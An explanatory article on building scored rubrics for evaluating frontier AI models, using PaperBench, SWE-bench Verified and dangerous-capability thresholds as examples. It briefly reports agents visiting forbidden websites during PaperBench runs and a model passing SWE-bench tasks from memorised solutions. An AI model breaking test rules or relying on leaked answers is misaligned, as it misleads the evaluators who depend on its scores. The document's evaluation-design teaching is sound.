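# Designing Scored Sub-Claims in Evaluation Rubrics for Frontier AI Models

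## What a scored sub-claim is and how it leads to a verdict

In a rubric-based evaluation of an AI model, graders mark the model's work against written requirements, and a formula turns their marks into a score. Evaluators use these tests on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, when the work has no single right answer that a program could check against, such as a spreadsheet for a company takeover, a clinical assessment, or a replication of someone else's research. They start with a claim about the model, break it into sub-claims small enough to test, score each one, and combine the scores into a verdict of pass or fail. Each step involves a choice, so two evaluators can start with the same model output and reach opposite verdicts.

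The procedure comes from education, where examiners mark essays using a scoring guide, or rubric. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, the American testing organisation, distinguishes two ways of marking. In holistic scoring the examiner makes a single judgement of the whole answer, while in analytic scoring the examiner awards points separately for specific features. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes a move in AI evaluation from holistic towards analytic scoring. Up to 2023, developers relied largely on overall judgements and single preference scores, which gave little insight into why a model succeeded or failed. Programs could verify answers in mathematics and coding, but they had nothing to check against in the open-ended tasks that models were increasingly taking on.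 Evaluators responded by writing down what a good answer contains.

### From claim to verdict

The *claim* is the statement about a model that an evaluation has to settle. ETS uses the word similarly for statements about people, and its glossary gives a broad example (reading at second-grade level) and a narrow one (decoding initial consonants). An examiner can listen to a child decode a consonant but can't mark second-grade reading directly. A broad claim is therefore divided into *sub-claims*, which are parts that an evaluator can test and score separately.

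Suppose the claim is that an AI model can reproduce a computational experiment from a published paper unaided. PaperBench tests a similar ability at scale, using machine-learning papers. An evaluator might divide the claim into three sub-claims: that the AI model can build the computational model the paper describes, such as a simulation, that it can run it, and that it can validate the result.

Each sub-claim needs one or more *criteria*, written requirements that a grader marks for one output, usually as met or not met. Here building has four criteria, running has three and validating has three. A criterion for running might be that the program finishes without an error, and one for validating might be that the output includes a comparison of the main result with the published value. *From Structure to Validity* (2026), a study of rubrics that language models generate, calls a criterion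 atomic if it contains exactly one requirement that can fail independently. "The program finishes and its output matches the paper" is not atomic, because a program can finish with the wrong output. The grader would then have to record a pass and a failure with a single mark.

Each criterion in *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, comes with a justification, a number from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and separate true-or-false marks from a clinician and three language models. The number sets the *weight*, which is the share of the total score that a criterion or sub-claim carries. If the numbers for all the criteria add up to 50, a criterion rated 5 is worth a tenth of the total. The *rubric* is the full set of criteria with their weights and scoring instructions. In *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests models on professional spreadsheets,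 rubrics have between 3 and 30 criteria, about 11 on average.

The *grader* is the person, program, or language model that marks a criterion. The literature calls a language model in this role an LLM judge. *KWBench* (2026) tests whether models notice the real problem in a piece of office work without being prompted to look for it. Its judge receives the output and one of the fifteen criteria at a time, and returns pass or fail. Because it never sees the other criteria, it cannot excuse a failure on one because of a success on another. But it reads the whole output each time, so a good general impression could still influence every mark, a tendency that ETS lists as the halo effect.

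An *aggregation rule* is the formula that turns many marks into one result. Write m₁ to mₙ for the marks, each 1 for met and 0 for not met, and w₁ to wₙ for the weights, which add up to 1. The weighted average is

S = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

This is a *compensatory rule*, since strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. An *all-pass rule* requires every mark to be 1, so the weights have no effect. *GDP.xlsx* ranks models this way, by the share of attempts that meet every criterion. A *gate* is a criterion or sub-claim whose failure fails the whole, whatever the other scores. The rubrics in *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test on financial modelling, start with a gate that rejects fundamentally invalid submissions before anyone spends effort on the remaining categories.

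The *cut score* comes last. It is the number that separates pass from fail on one evaluation. The verdict is what the evaluator then concludes about the claim.

Some evaluators go from sub-claims to a verdict without using numbers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates studies in words on three kinds of validity and classes a claim as speculative if it has an "insufficient" rating on any of them, which is effectively a gate. The paper describes its rules as "a transparent decision procedure rather than a validated measurement instrument". The same caveat would suit many weighted averages, because their decimals can make a chosen rule look like a measured quantity.

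An evaluation can also record a verdict separately from the score. In *ResearchFlow-Eval* (2026), AI systems carry out a research project with several findings to establish. The judge rates how far the system advanced each finding, and these ratings count toward the score. The judge also records whether the evidence met the success criterion for that finding, but this yes-or-no verdict does not affect the score. A system can therefore earn credit for progress on a finding it never established.

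For the experiment above, suppose two models make one attempt each and a grader marks all ten criteria.

| Sub-claim | Criteria | Met by Model A | Met by Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Running it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Validating the result | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Model A built and ran the experiment without fault but met none of the validation criteria, while Model B partly completed every stage. The evaluator cannot decide whether either model can reproduce a published experiment unaided until they have fixed the weights, the aggregation rule and the cut score.

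### Two uses of a verdict

*GDP.xlsx*, *KWBench* and *FrontierFinance* measure how good a model's work is, so a pass is good news. Evaluators also score sub-claims to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and in that use a high score is a warning.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes this second use. Developers' safety policies contain *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary, and the tests help evaluators judge whether a model has reached one. Evaluators may conclude from the evidence that the capability is present (*rule it in*) or absent (*rule it out*).

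Both uses appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic reports improvements over the previous model in coding, scientific reasoning and long professional tasks. It treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities, which relate to the synthesis of known chemical or biological weapons, and deploys it with expanded biological safeguards. It does not treat the model as having "CB-2" capabilities, which relate to novel weapons, partly because several weaknesses that it had considered disqualifying in an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not improved. On a test of quality those weaknesses would be faults to repair, but here they are evidence that the model does not have CB-2 capabilities.

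If a harmful task needs every one of several steps, showing that a model cannot do one of them is enough to rule out the whole task, while ruling it in takes evidence on all of them. But how much a failed step matters depends on who is using the model. A zero for validation, like Model A's, would be a serious obstacle for a novice who relied on the model for everything, but a minor one for an expert who could validate the result herself. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno similarly argues that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm, and that whether it does so depends on what a given actor already has.

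Sub-claims can also be negative. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a structured argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument is divided into sub-claims that the system does not cross particular capability red lines, each supported by evidence. Every sub-claim has to hold, so doubt about any of them lowers confidence in the overall claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines how to work out confidence in the overall claim from confidence in its parts. In the simplest case, with three independent sub-claims and 90% confidence in each, confidence that all three hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%.

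Which mistake is worse depends on whether a score is used to judge quality or safety. ETS distinguishes two decision errors, failing a test taker who deserves to pass and passing one who deserves to fail. Moving the cut score to make one error rarer makes the other more common. A company that wants dependable spreadsheets will worry most about passing a model that deserves to fail. For dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Model Forum reasons the other way. It holds that missing a harmful capability has graver consequences than testing a harmless model further, so developers may prefer to send too many models on for closer assessment. An evaluator who takes a cut score from a quality benchmark and uses it for a safety decision therefore also adopts someone else's judgment about which mistake is worse.

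### Error, reliability and validity

Decision errors happen because a score from one occasion is an imperfect guide to what the model usually does. Classical test theory, the standard account in educational measurement, writes this as

observed score = true score + error

The true score is the average a test taker would get over a very large set of possible testing conditions, such as all possible versions of the test or all possible scorers. The error is the difference between a particular score and that average. Nobody can observe a true score, and it is hard to estimate one well for people, since a pupil who sits the same exam twenty times will remember the questions. Evaluators can estimate an AI model's true score more easily because they can start a fresh copy of the model for every run.

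*KWBench* ran each model three times on the full set of tasks, and the best and worst runs typically differed by 1 to 3 percentage points. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst of three runs averages about 1.7 standard deviations, so the standard error of a single run is between about 0.6 and 1.8 points. With a standard error of 1.5, a model with a true score of 39 would pass a cut score of 40 in about one run out of four. A model with a true score of 30 would almost never pass, so an error of this size matters little except near the cut score.

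*Reliability* is how consistently an evaluation gives the same result when repeated with new runs or new graders. The *KWBench* figure of 1 to 3 points leaves out variation between judges, because the judge, its prompt and the rubric stayed the same throughout. *ResearchFlow-Eval* checks for this variation by having a second judge, from a different company, rescore every run with the same rubrics and evidence.

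Repetition exposes only random error. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models as judges, distinguishes this from systematic error, which pushes scores in a consistent direction. If the person who wrote a criterion for Model A's experiment miscopied the published value, every correct reproduction would fail that criterion on every run and with every careful grader, so the result would be perfectly reliable but wrong. In the equation above, such a mistake is part of the true score, so averaging cannot remove it.

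*Validity* is whether a score measures what the claim is about. Strictly, it belongs to a particular use of the score, not to the test itself. ETS notes that scores can be highly valid for one purpose and much less valid for another. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a proposed protocol for AI evaluation, points out that turning an abstract ability into tasks and metrics always introduces assumptions, which can fail even when the measurement is reliable.

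*Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to find those assumptions. It separates four levels: the broad background concept, a systematized version with an explicit definition, the measurement instrument, and the individual measurements. In the running example, the background concept is the ability to reproduce research, the instrument is the rubric of ten criteria, and the measurements are the marks in the table. The second level is missing because nobody has yet said which experiments count, how close a result has to be, or what "unaided" excludes. Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers appear to go straight from the first level to the third. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) gives some evidence of how often this happens, citing a review by Bean and colleagues in which more than half of the benchmarks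 used a contested definition or none.

For example, none of the three sub-claims tests the "unaided" part of the claim. A person could repair a broken software installation halfway through Model A's attempt without changing any of the ten marks. The evaluator has to ensure through the test conditions that the model works unaided, or add a criterion for it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of failure as construct underrepresentation, where the measure covers only part of the ability. Its counterpart is construct-irrelevant variance, where something other than the ability affects the score, such as fluent or lengthy prose.

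Underrepresentation can change a conclusion about danger. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025 found that model access had no significant effect on completing the multistage work. The protocol result is sound evidence for a sub-claim about writing protocols, but not for a verdict on producing viruses.

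Agreement among measures does not establish validity either. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), several indicators may agree because they share a bias, and an index made of several components needs a defensible reason for including each one and for the weight it gets. In a rubric, three LLM judges that all favour confident prose will agree, and a weighted total depends on how important its designer believed each part to be.

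*Comparability* is the degree to which the same score or verdict means the same thing in two evaluations. ETS warns that raw scores on two versions of one exam are not comparable, since the questions on one may be harder. AI benchmarks differ more fundamentally, in both their scoring rules and their choice of tasks. A model that misses one criterion in ten on every spreadsheet task would score 90% under an equally weighted average and zero under the all-pass rule of *GDP.xlsx*. The choice of tasks matters as much as the scoring rule. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* kept a clinical task only if three frontier models averaged below 0.60 on it, and the averages on its five tasks ranged from 0.09 to 0.57. A score of 0.5 on those tasks measures how a model does on problems selected for being hard for those three models, and is weak evidence of how it would do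 on everyday cases.

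## Writing sub-claims and criteria

Graders can only give credit for what the criteria mention, so whoever writes the criteria decides much of the verdict before any model runs. Evaluators generally start by stating the claim precisely enough that an output could prove it wrong. They then list what must be true for the claim to hold, split each item until a grader can check every part separately, and write down what evidence earns credit for each part. Finally, they try the rubric on real outputs and usually have to revise an earlier step.

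To show this with the running example, suppose the published paper simulates an epidemic in a town and reports that closing the schools lowers the peak number of daily cases by 30%. The claim could then be that the model, given the paper and an ordinary computer but no human help and no access to the authors' code, writes and runs a simulation and reports a fall in the peak of between 27% and 33%. This wording defines "unaided" and how close the result has to be, which the first version did not. It covers only one paper, so a claim about published experiments in general would need many more papers.

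The ten criteria might then read as follows.

| No. | Sub-claim | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building | The code divides the population into the paper's four age groups. |
| 2 | Building | The code uses the infection rates from the paper. |
| 3 | Building | The code closes the schools on day 20. |
| 4 | Building | The code includes a version in which the schools stay open. |
| 5 | Running | The program finishes without an error on a clean machine. |
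| 6 | Running | The log records 100 runs with the schools closed. |
| 7 | Running | The log records 100 runs with the schools open. |
| 8 | Validating | The output reports a fall in the peak of between 27% and 33%. |
| 9 | Validating | The output compares its own figure with the published 30%. |
| 10 | Validating | The output reports how much the figure varies between runs. |

An evaluator can check such a list in two ways. If an output could meet every criterion and the claim could still be false, a criterion is missing. If the claim could be true of an output that fails one of the criteria, that criterion is too strict. Criterion 10 may be too strict, because a model can reproduce the result without reporting its spread. The evaluator has to either drop it or state that the claim includes competent reporting, as we assume here.

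Model A met the first seven criteria but stopped after saving the daily case counts, so it gave no figure for the fall. Model B reported a figure, its spread and a comparison with the published value, but the figure was wrong. Only criterion 8 requires the result to be correct, and neither model met it. The other nine record progress towards a correct result, so they are much more useful for judging how far a model got than for judging whether it succeeded.

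### Splitting research papers in PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), from OpenAI, applies this kind of decomposition on a large scale. It uses 20 papers that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, chose for special presentation in 2024. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and edit files, receives a paper and clarifications from its authors, but not the rubric, and has to write code that reproduces the results. The evaluators then run the code on a fresh machine to distinguish results the code produces from results the agent merely typed in.

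The evaluators enforced "unaided" through the test conditions. Each paper came with a list of forbidden websites, including those hosting the authors' code, and a program searched the agents' logs for them. Ten of the 646 runs had used a forbidden site, and the evaluators set their scores to zero.

Each rubric is a tree. The top entry is a statement such as "The core contributions of the paper have been reproduced." The next level might have one entry per contribution, and the levels below go into finer detail. The lowest entries, the leaves, are the criteria, and a grader marks each as pass or fail. If all the entries under a higher entry hold, it holds too, so graders only have to mark the leaves. The designers kept splitting entries until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each leaf in less than 15 minutes. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, from 69 in the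 smallest to 1,963 in the largest.

The 15-minute rule limits the grader's effort, regardless of how hard the requirement is for the model. It also depends on the grader, since, as Starace and colleagues point out, a more reliable judge needs a less finely split rubric. They tried this by merging everything below a chosen depth into single items, which an LLM judge scored between 0 and 1. On one submission, merging below the third level gave almost the same total at a tenth of the cost, but they saw unsatisfactory results in other cases. Even when the total barely changes, merging makes it harder to tell which requirement the model failed.

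The leaves come in three types. The table gives the total number of each across the 20 papers, and the scores of two candidates. One is OpenAI's o1, and the other is the best of three attempts by people with or working towards a PhD in machine learning, on three of the papers.

| Leaf type | What the grader asks | Leaves | o1 | Best human attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | Does the code appear to implement this correctly? | 3,674 | 43.3% | 72.4% |
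| Execution | Did this step run? | 4,076 | 4.5% | 20.4% |
| Result match | Do the outputs show the paper's result? | 566 | 0.0% | 8.9% |

One of the papers is about predicting which examples a language model will forget when it learns something new. A code leaf requires code that generates a model's predictions on a named dataset. An execution leaf requires that the evaluation of one forecasting method has run and recorded its scores. A result leaf requires those scores to show that removing one component of the method makes the forecasts worse.

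The designers added credit for code and execution because they wanted scores to rise gradually as agents improve. Result leaves would be enough in principle, since replication means matching the results, but with those alone nearly every attempt would have scored close to zero. Nobody can establish by reading a large program that it is fully correct, so code leaves alone would not be enough in practice, even though fully correct code produces the correct results.

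Only about 7% of the leaves assess results, although the designers' weights, not the number of leaves, determine how much each leaf counts. A middling score may therefore reflect a lot of plausible code and no reproduced findings, as o1's did. The distinction between the three types has held up better than the model scores, which come from systems that much stronger ones have long since replaced.

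Each tree took several weeks to make. Two research engineers drafted it, colleagues reviewed it several times, and one of the paper's original authors then checked it under a formal agreement. The team approached 42 authors to find 20 who would take part. Even so, Starace and colleagues write that many other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid. An author's approval is good evidence that a rubric contains no mistakes about the paper, but weaker evidence that another author would have divided the paper in the same way.

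Starace and colleagues also identify a flaw in the design. Later leaves depend on earlier ones, but the tree does not record which. In the epidemic example, a crash at the start would make a model fail criteria 5, 6, 7 and probably 8, so a single missing bracket could take away four marks out of ten. They suggest adding a dependency graph, which would let a reader distinguish one fault with four consequences from four separate faults.

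### What a cheap proxy leaves out

Running o1 on the full PaperBench evaluation cost about $8,000, plus grading, so the team also released a code-only variant. It skips rerunning the submission on a fresh machine and grades only the rubric's code leaves. This cuts the cost of grading a submission from about $66 to $10, and the team expected it to halve the cost of running the agents.

For o1, scores on the two versions correlated at r = 0.48, which the team calls weak. Squaring that figure gives 0.23, so the code-only score accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score. Some of even that overlap comes from the construction, because the code leaves count towards the full score too. The team also fitted a line:

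full score = 0.45 × code-only score + 0.05

For o1's average code-only score of 43.4%, the fitted line gives a full-version score of 24.5%, and the actual average was 24.4%. This match is expected, because a line fitted in the usual way always passes through the averages of its data. It is little evidence that a code-only score predicts the full score of any particular attempt, and no evidence about a different model, whose skill at running code may relate differently to its skill at writing it.

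The scores by leaf type show that a model can be better than another at writing code but worse at getting experiments to run. In the main set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 35.4% on code leaves and o1 earned 19.5%, but on execution leaves Claude earned 1.8% and o1 earned 5.7%. An evaluator who graded only the code would have wrongly concluded that Claude was better at getting experiments to run. Newer models on a later benchmark, PaperBenchX, still do worst at the end, averaging about 63% for modelling and 43% for validation.

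A proxy like this still works well for deciding whether to run the next, more expensive test. An agent that has to work from scratch cannot replicate a paper without writing the code, so a code score near zero is a good reason to stop and save the money. A high score justifies running the next test, but it doesn't support any stronger conclusion.

### Testing the rubric before the model

*PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extended paper reproduction to 93 tasks in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry, most of which require specialist simulation software. Its rubrics are far shorter than PaperBench's, with a median of 38 criteria per task compared with an average of about 416. The work is useful here because of how much the team checked before scoring any AI model.

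A domain expert chooses a claim in a published paper and specifies the figure or table to reproduce, the conditions, the evidence that would support the claim, and the alternative methods that a grader should accept. The expert then reproduces the figure or table in the same software environment that the AI agent will use. This reference run shows that the task is possible with the available software and time, and it produces real logs and numbers to base the criteria on.

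The expert writes the rubric only at this point, specifying the required evidence, scoring rule, tolerance and weight for each criterion. A second reference run follows, starting from a clean copy of the environment and using the same entry point that agents will use. It shows whether the first run relied on a file left over on the expert's machine. For the epidemic simulation, several reference runs would also help to set the tolerance. If a correct program produces reductions of 28% to 32% depending on its random numbers, a tolerance of 29% to 31% will fail some correct reproductions.

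The expert then calibrates the rubric by scoring a successful workflow, a partly successful one and an invalid one, and checking that the rubric gives full, partial and no credit in the right places. The invalid case matters most because it should look plausible and still fail. Two other experts then review the task independently. If a fault in the scope, the environment or the reference run turns up during this review or an earlier check, the task goes back to the beginning. If the fault is in the rubric or the scoring, the experts go back to writing criteria. In both cases, they repeat every later check that the change affects. The whole process took about ten hours per task and more than 1,000 hours in total.

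In one of the team's published tasks, the agent has to simulate how light resonates in a grating made of thin layers, first without slots and then with slots of four different widths. One criterion checks that the simulated grating has the six specified layers. Another checks that a rerun regenerates the raw data and logs. Others test the physics, for instance whether the results converge as the simulation becomes finer. Because the agent can read the published values in the paper, the task instructions forbid it from using them to fill gaps. It must report any resonance it cannot identify as unresolved.

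Wu and colleagues also keep a set of deliberately damaged submissions. In one kind of test, they corrupt a single input or figure and confirm that only the criteria depending on it lose credit. In another, they submit nothing and confirm that the empty submission earns no credit for completion. They pair the damaged submissions with valid ones, including some that present the data in a different but acceptable format, because a grader that rejected everything would catch every damaged submission.

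An evaluator with far less money can use this method. For example, they can change one infection rate in a correct solution to the epidemic task and grade it again. The solution should then fail criterion 2, and it may also fail criterion 8, since the result depends on the rate. If it fails criterion 1 as well, either that criterion is worded unclearly or the grader is scoring on a general impression.

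Calibration only covers submissions the experts think of. A model may solve the task by a route none of them considered, or fake a solution in a way none of them foresaw, so the first real outputs deserve a careful reading regardless of the calibration results.

### Drafting criteria with a language model

Writing a rubric takes ten hours per task, which is a strong incentive to let a language model do it. Starace and colleagues tried this with the frontier models of early 2025 and found them excellent at summarising papers but unable to write a reliable rubric from start to finish. *From Structure to Validity* tests two parts of rubric writing separately, finding criteria and choosing between them.

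For the first part, the researchers used 1,500 tasks, half of them medical, for which experts had already written criteria. One language model drafted rubrics both as a flat list, written in one go, and as a tree, for which it started with a few broad branches and decided at each one whether to split it further. A second model judged coverage, the share of the experts' criteria that the draft fully included. Building a tree takes more calls to the model than writing a list, so in a third condition the researchers repeated the flat list as many times as the tree had needed calls and averaged the results.

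| Model judging coverage | One flat list | Repeated flat lists, averaged | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.2% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 42.1% | 41.1% | 43.9% |

The tree came first with both judges, but the evidence for it is weaker than the ranking suggests. Averaging repeated lists should not in itself raise coverage, yet by DeepSeek's count it added 4.6 points, and the tree added only 0.6 more. Differences of several points can therefore arise here without a tree. It would have been fairer to compare the tree with a single list made by merging the repeated lists and removing duplicates, as a person with several drafts would do.

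The low coverage matters more than the gap between methods. Even the tree missed 43% to 56% of what the experts had asked for, depending on the judge. A tree is a sensible way to organise the search for criteria, but someone who knows the field still has to look for what is missing from the draft.

The second experiment started from model-written rubrics for 750 tasks and compared ways of choosing revisions to them. Choosing by wording meant that a model looked only at the text of the criteria, for example at whether each contained a single checkable requirement. Choosing by behaviour meant trying the criteria on six sample responses to the task, two strong, two medium and two weak, with two LLM judges scoring every response. The researchers then preferred the set of criteria with the highest value of

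U = D − V − 0.10R − 0.02(k − 1)

Here D is how much the scores vary between responses, and V is how much the two judges differ on the same response. R is the share of pairs of criteria whose scores have a correlation above 0.90, and k is the number of criteria. The formula therefore favours a short set of criteria that separates good responses from bad ones, gets the same marks from both judges and does not measure one thing twice.

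| How the criteria were chosen | Separation of responses | Disagreement between judges | Invalid criteria | Preferred response ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, no selection | 0.511 | 0.275 | not measured | 48.1% |
| By wording | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 48.4% |
| By behaviour | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.84% | 49.0% |
| By wording, then behaviour | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.9% |

Choosing by behaviour alone gave the best separation and the least disagreement, but 17.84% of the revisions it selected were invalid. This is expected, because no term in the formula depends on what the task asked for. For example, "The code contains comments" might separate good epidemic simulations from bad ones, and every grader would agree on it, but the claim does not require comments. The zeros in the table are less impressive than they appear, because the same wording check, run by a language model,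 both defined invalid criteria and filtered them out.

The last column shows how often the rubric gave the higher score to the response that people had preferred. All four figures are close to chance. With 750 pairs, the standard error of each is about 1.8 points, so a gain of 1.8 points over the first draft is weak evidence that the selection helped. The complete method that the researchers later built, which uses both checks, provides better evidence. Removing the wording check lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks tested, and on one of them from 64.3% to 50.4%. Removing the behaviour check lowered accuracy by about 6 points on that benchmark and made almost no difference on another. This supports checking the wording first and then using sample responses to choose among the criteria that pass.

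### Common faults and how to rewrite them

Most faults in criteria are easy to fix once noticed. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, gave their expert authors six rules that cover many of these faults. The example about Canada below comes from that paper, and the one about two chapters comes from *From Structure to Validity*, where the task is a school question about the book *Hidden Figures*.

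| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compound criterion | Explains how the text connects to both Chapter One and the Prologue. | Explains how the text connects to Chapter One. / Explains how the text connects to the Prologue. |
| Vague value word | The figure agrees well with the paper. | The output reports a fall of between 27% and 33%. |
| Fact left out | Mentions the capital of Canada. | Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa. |
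| Overlap | The program finishes without an error. / The log shows no crash. | The program finishes without an error. |
| Missing necessary step | The output reports a fall of between 27% and 33%. | A file that the program creates during the clean run reports a fall of between 27% and 33%. |
| Rejects correct answers | The file results.csv reports the fall. | Any file that the program creates during the clean run reports the fall. |

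Vague words such as "well", "appropriate" or "relevant" leave graders to set the threshold themselves, and two graders will often set it differently. Leaving out a fact does similar harm, because the grader has to supply it from memory. Criterion 2 in the epidemic rubric is also faulty by this standard, because it refers to "the infection rates from the paper" when it would be safer to list them. When several answers are acceptable, Abdoli and colleagues ask authors to list them all, as in a criterion that accepts any one of the three winners of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

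Overlapping criteria penalize a model twice for one mistake. An evaluator can test two criteria for overlap by imagining one output that meets only the first and another that meets only the second. If neither output is possible, the criteria are duplicates and one should be removed. If only one is possible, one criterion depends on the other, as a correct result depends on a program that runs, and the evaluator may want to keep both to give partial credit. Overlap can remain even after careful rewriting. The improved *Hidden Figures* rubric splits the compound criterion correctly, but it has one criterion for supporting the Chapter One connection with details and another for supporting the connections in general with relevant evidence. A pupil who gives no evidence about Chapter One could fail both.

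A missing step is harder to see because nothing on the page looks wrong. Abdoli and colleagues require that a response that meets every criterion and makes none of the listed errors be a good answer. The original criterion 8 fails this test, since a model could write "30%" in its output without simulating anything. The rewritten version ties the figure to the clean run, but a program that only printed "30%" would still satisfy it. Only the building criteria rule out such a program, which is a reason to read the code even when the result is right.

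Tests that reject correct answers did the most visible damage in SWE-bench Verified, for a time the standard measure of how well models write software. It contains 500 problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, the model reads a description of a fault and changes the code. The criteria are hidden tests, small programs that check the changed code, and the model has to pass all of them. OpenAI released this version in August 2024 to remove unfair problems, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

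OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its paper *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team verified every fault they found. The tests or the description had serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited problems.

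- In 35.5% the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. In one problem from the project pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working solution that calls the function something else fails.
- In 18.8% the tests were too wide and checked for things that the description had not asked for. The original fix for one problem in the project SymPy had dealt with three separate faults. The description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
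- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% figure applies to the problems that were difficult for o3, where unfair tests would be concentrated. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible to pass by skill alone, a perfect programmer who had never seen the answers would score about 84%, so a cut score of 85% would have been out of reach. The best published result at the time was 80.9%. The audit doesn't show how many of the other 362 problems have tests that are too lenient, because it covered only problems that a model had failed.

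Unfair tests also favour models that have memorised the original solution. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter had been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it could have learned only from its training data. A correct solution by a model that had not memorised the parameter would have failed the tests.

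Two habits would catch many of these cases. The first is to trace every criterion back to the instructions. A draft rubric for the *Hidden Figures* question demanded complete sentences and at least two quoted phrases, though the question asked for neither. The second is to have someone solve the task by a different route from the reference solution and grade the result. Expert review alone is a weaker safeguard, since three reviewers had passed each of the 82 flawed problems. OpenAI advised developers to switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. According to the website NeuronFeed, the company later audited that benchmark too and found serious flaws in about 30% of its 731 public tasks, again including tests that were too strict.

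## Grading each criterion and measuring agreement

A carefully written criterion can still get different marks from different graders. An evaluator has to choose who or what marks each criterion and measure how much the marks would change with another grader.

### Programs, experts and language models

In the epidemic example, a program could mark criteria 5 to 7, since it only has to check that the simulation finished and count the runs in the log. The program costs almost nothing to run and gives the same mark every time. Criterion 1 is harder for a program to check, because there are many ways to write code that divides a population into age groups. An epidemiologist or an LLM judge would have to read the code.

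A program can grade consistently and still apply the wrong rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a program that marks answers to "What is the capital of France?" by searching for the word "Paris", and so accepts an answer that Paris is not the capital. The paper also cites a test of τ-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of a database. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, presumably because the right outcome was often to leave the database unchanged.

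Experts can recognise a correct solution that nobody anticipated, but they are slow: Starace and colleagues found that grading one PaperBench submission could take an expert tens of hours. LLM judges can also read solutions in any form, at a small fraction of the cost. However, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) lists earlier findings that LLM judges are biased towards long answers, answers in certain positions and text they wrote themselves. A common compromise is to have an LLM judge give most of the marks while experts mark a sample to see how far to trust it.

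### Binary marks, ordered scales and "cannot assess"

Most criteria so far have had two possible marks, met and not met. A criterion can also have an ordered scale, such as 1 to 5 for helpfulness, or unordered categories. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, present an open-source tool that handles all three. They tested it on 100 chatbot conversations, using Gemini 3 Flash as the LLM judge. The judge matched the reference mark exactly 87% of the time on the one binary criterion, factual accuracy, but only 38% to 58% of the time on four ordered scales. On those scales, it was within one step of the reference mark 85% to 93% of the time.

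This is weak evidence that binary marks are more reliable. A correct guess is more likely with two options than with several, and factual accuracy may be easier to judge than qualities such as naturalness. An ordered scale also keeps information that a binary mark discards. But if the verdict must be yes or no, someone has to decide which step counts as a pass, and two graders who are one step apart on either side of that cutoff will reach opposite verdicts. Binary marks suit requirements with a definite threshold, such as criterion 8, while ordered scales suit qualities that vary by degree, provided the rubric describes each step.

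Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a criterion is met. Autorubric lets the judge answer "cannot assess" instead of guessing, and offers several ways to score that answer. The choice can change the score a lot. Suppose Model B's run log is lost, so nobody can check criteria 6 and 7, one of which the model had met. It now has five criteria met, three not met and two unknown. With equal weights, leaving out the unknown criteria gives 5/8, or 62.5%. Counting them as zero gives 50%, and half credit gives 60%, the same as the model's original score.

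Leaving out criteria that lack evidence rewards a model for the gap, since a model that saves no logs isn't graded on any criterion that depends on them. Counting those criteria as zero penalizes the model instead, and in a test for dangerous capabilities this could make it look safer than it is. If the evaluator lost the log, it is best to run the model again. The criterion should be marked "not met" if the model failed to produce a log that the task required.

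### One criterion at a time or all together

To limit the halo effect, Rao and Callison-Burch call the judge separately for each criterion, as *KWBench* does. Starace and colleagues do the same for each leaf of a PaperBench rubric. Because the submissions are long, PaperBench's judge ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. This focuses the judge on relevant code, but if the decisive evidence is outside those ten files, the judge may fail a leaf that the submission meets.

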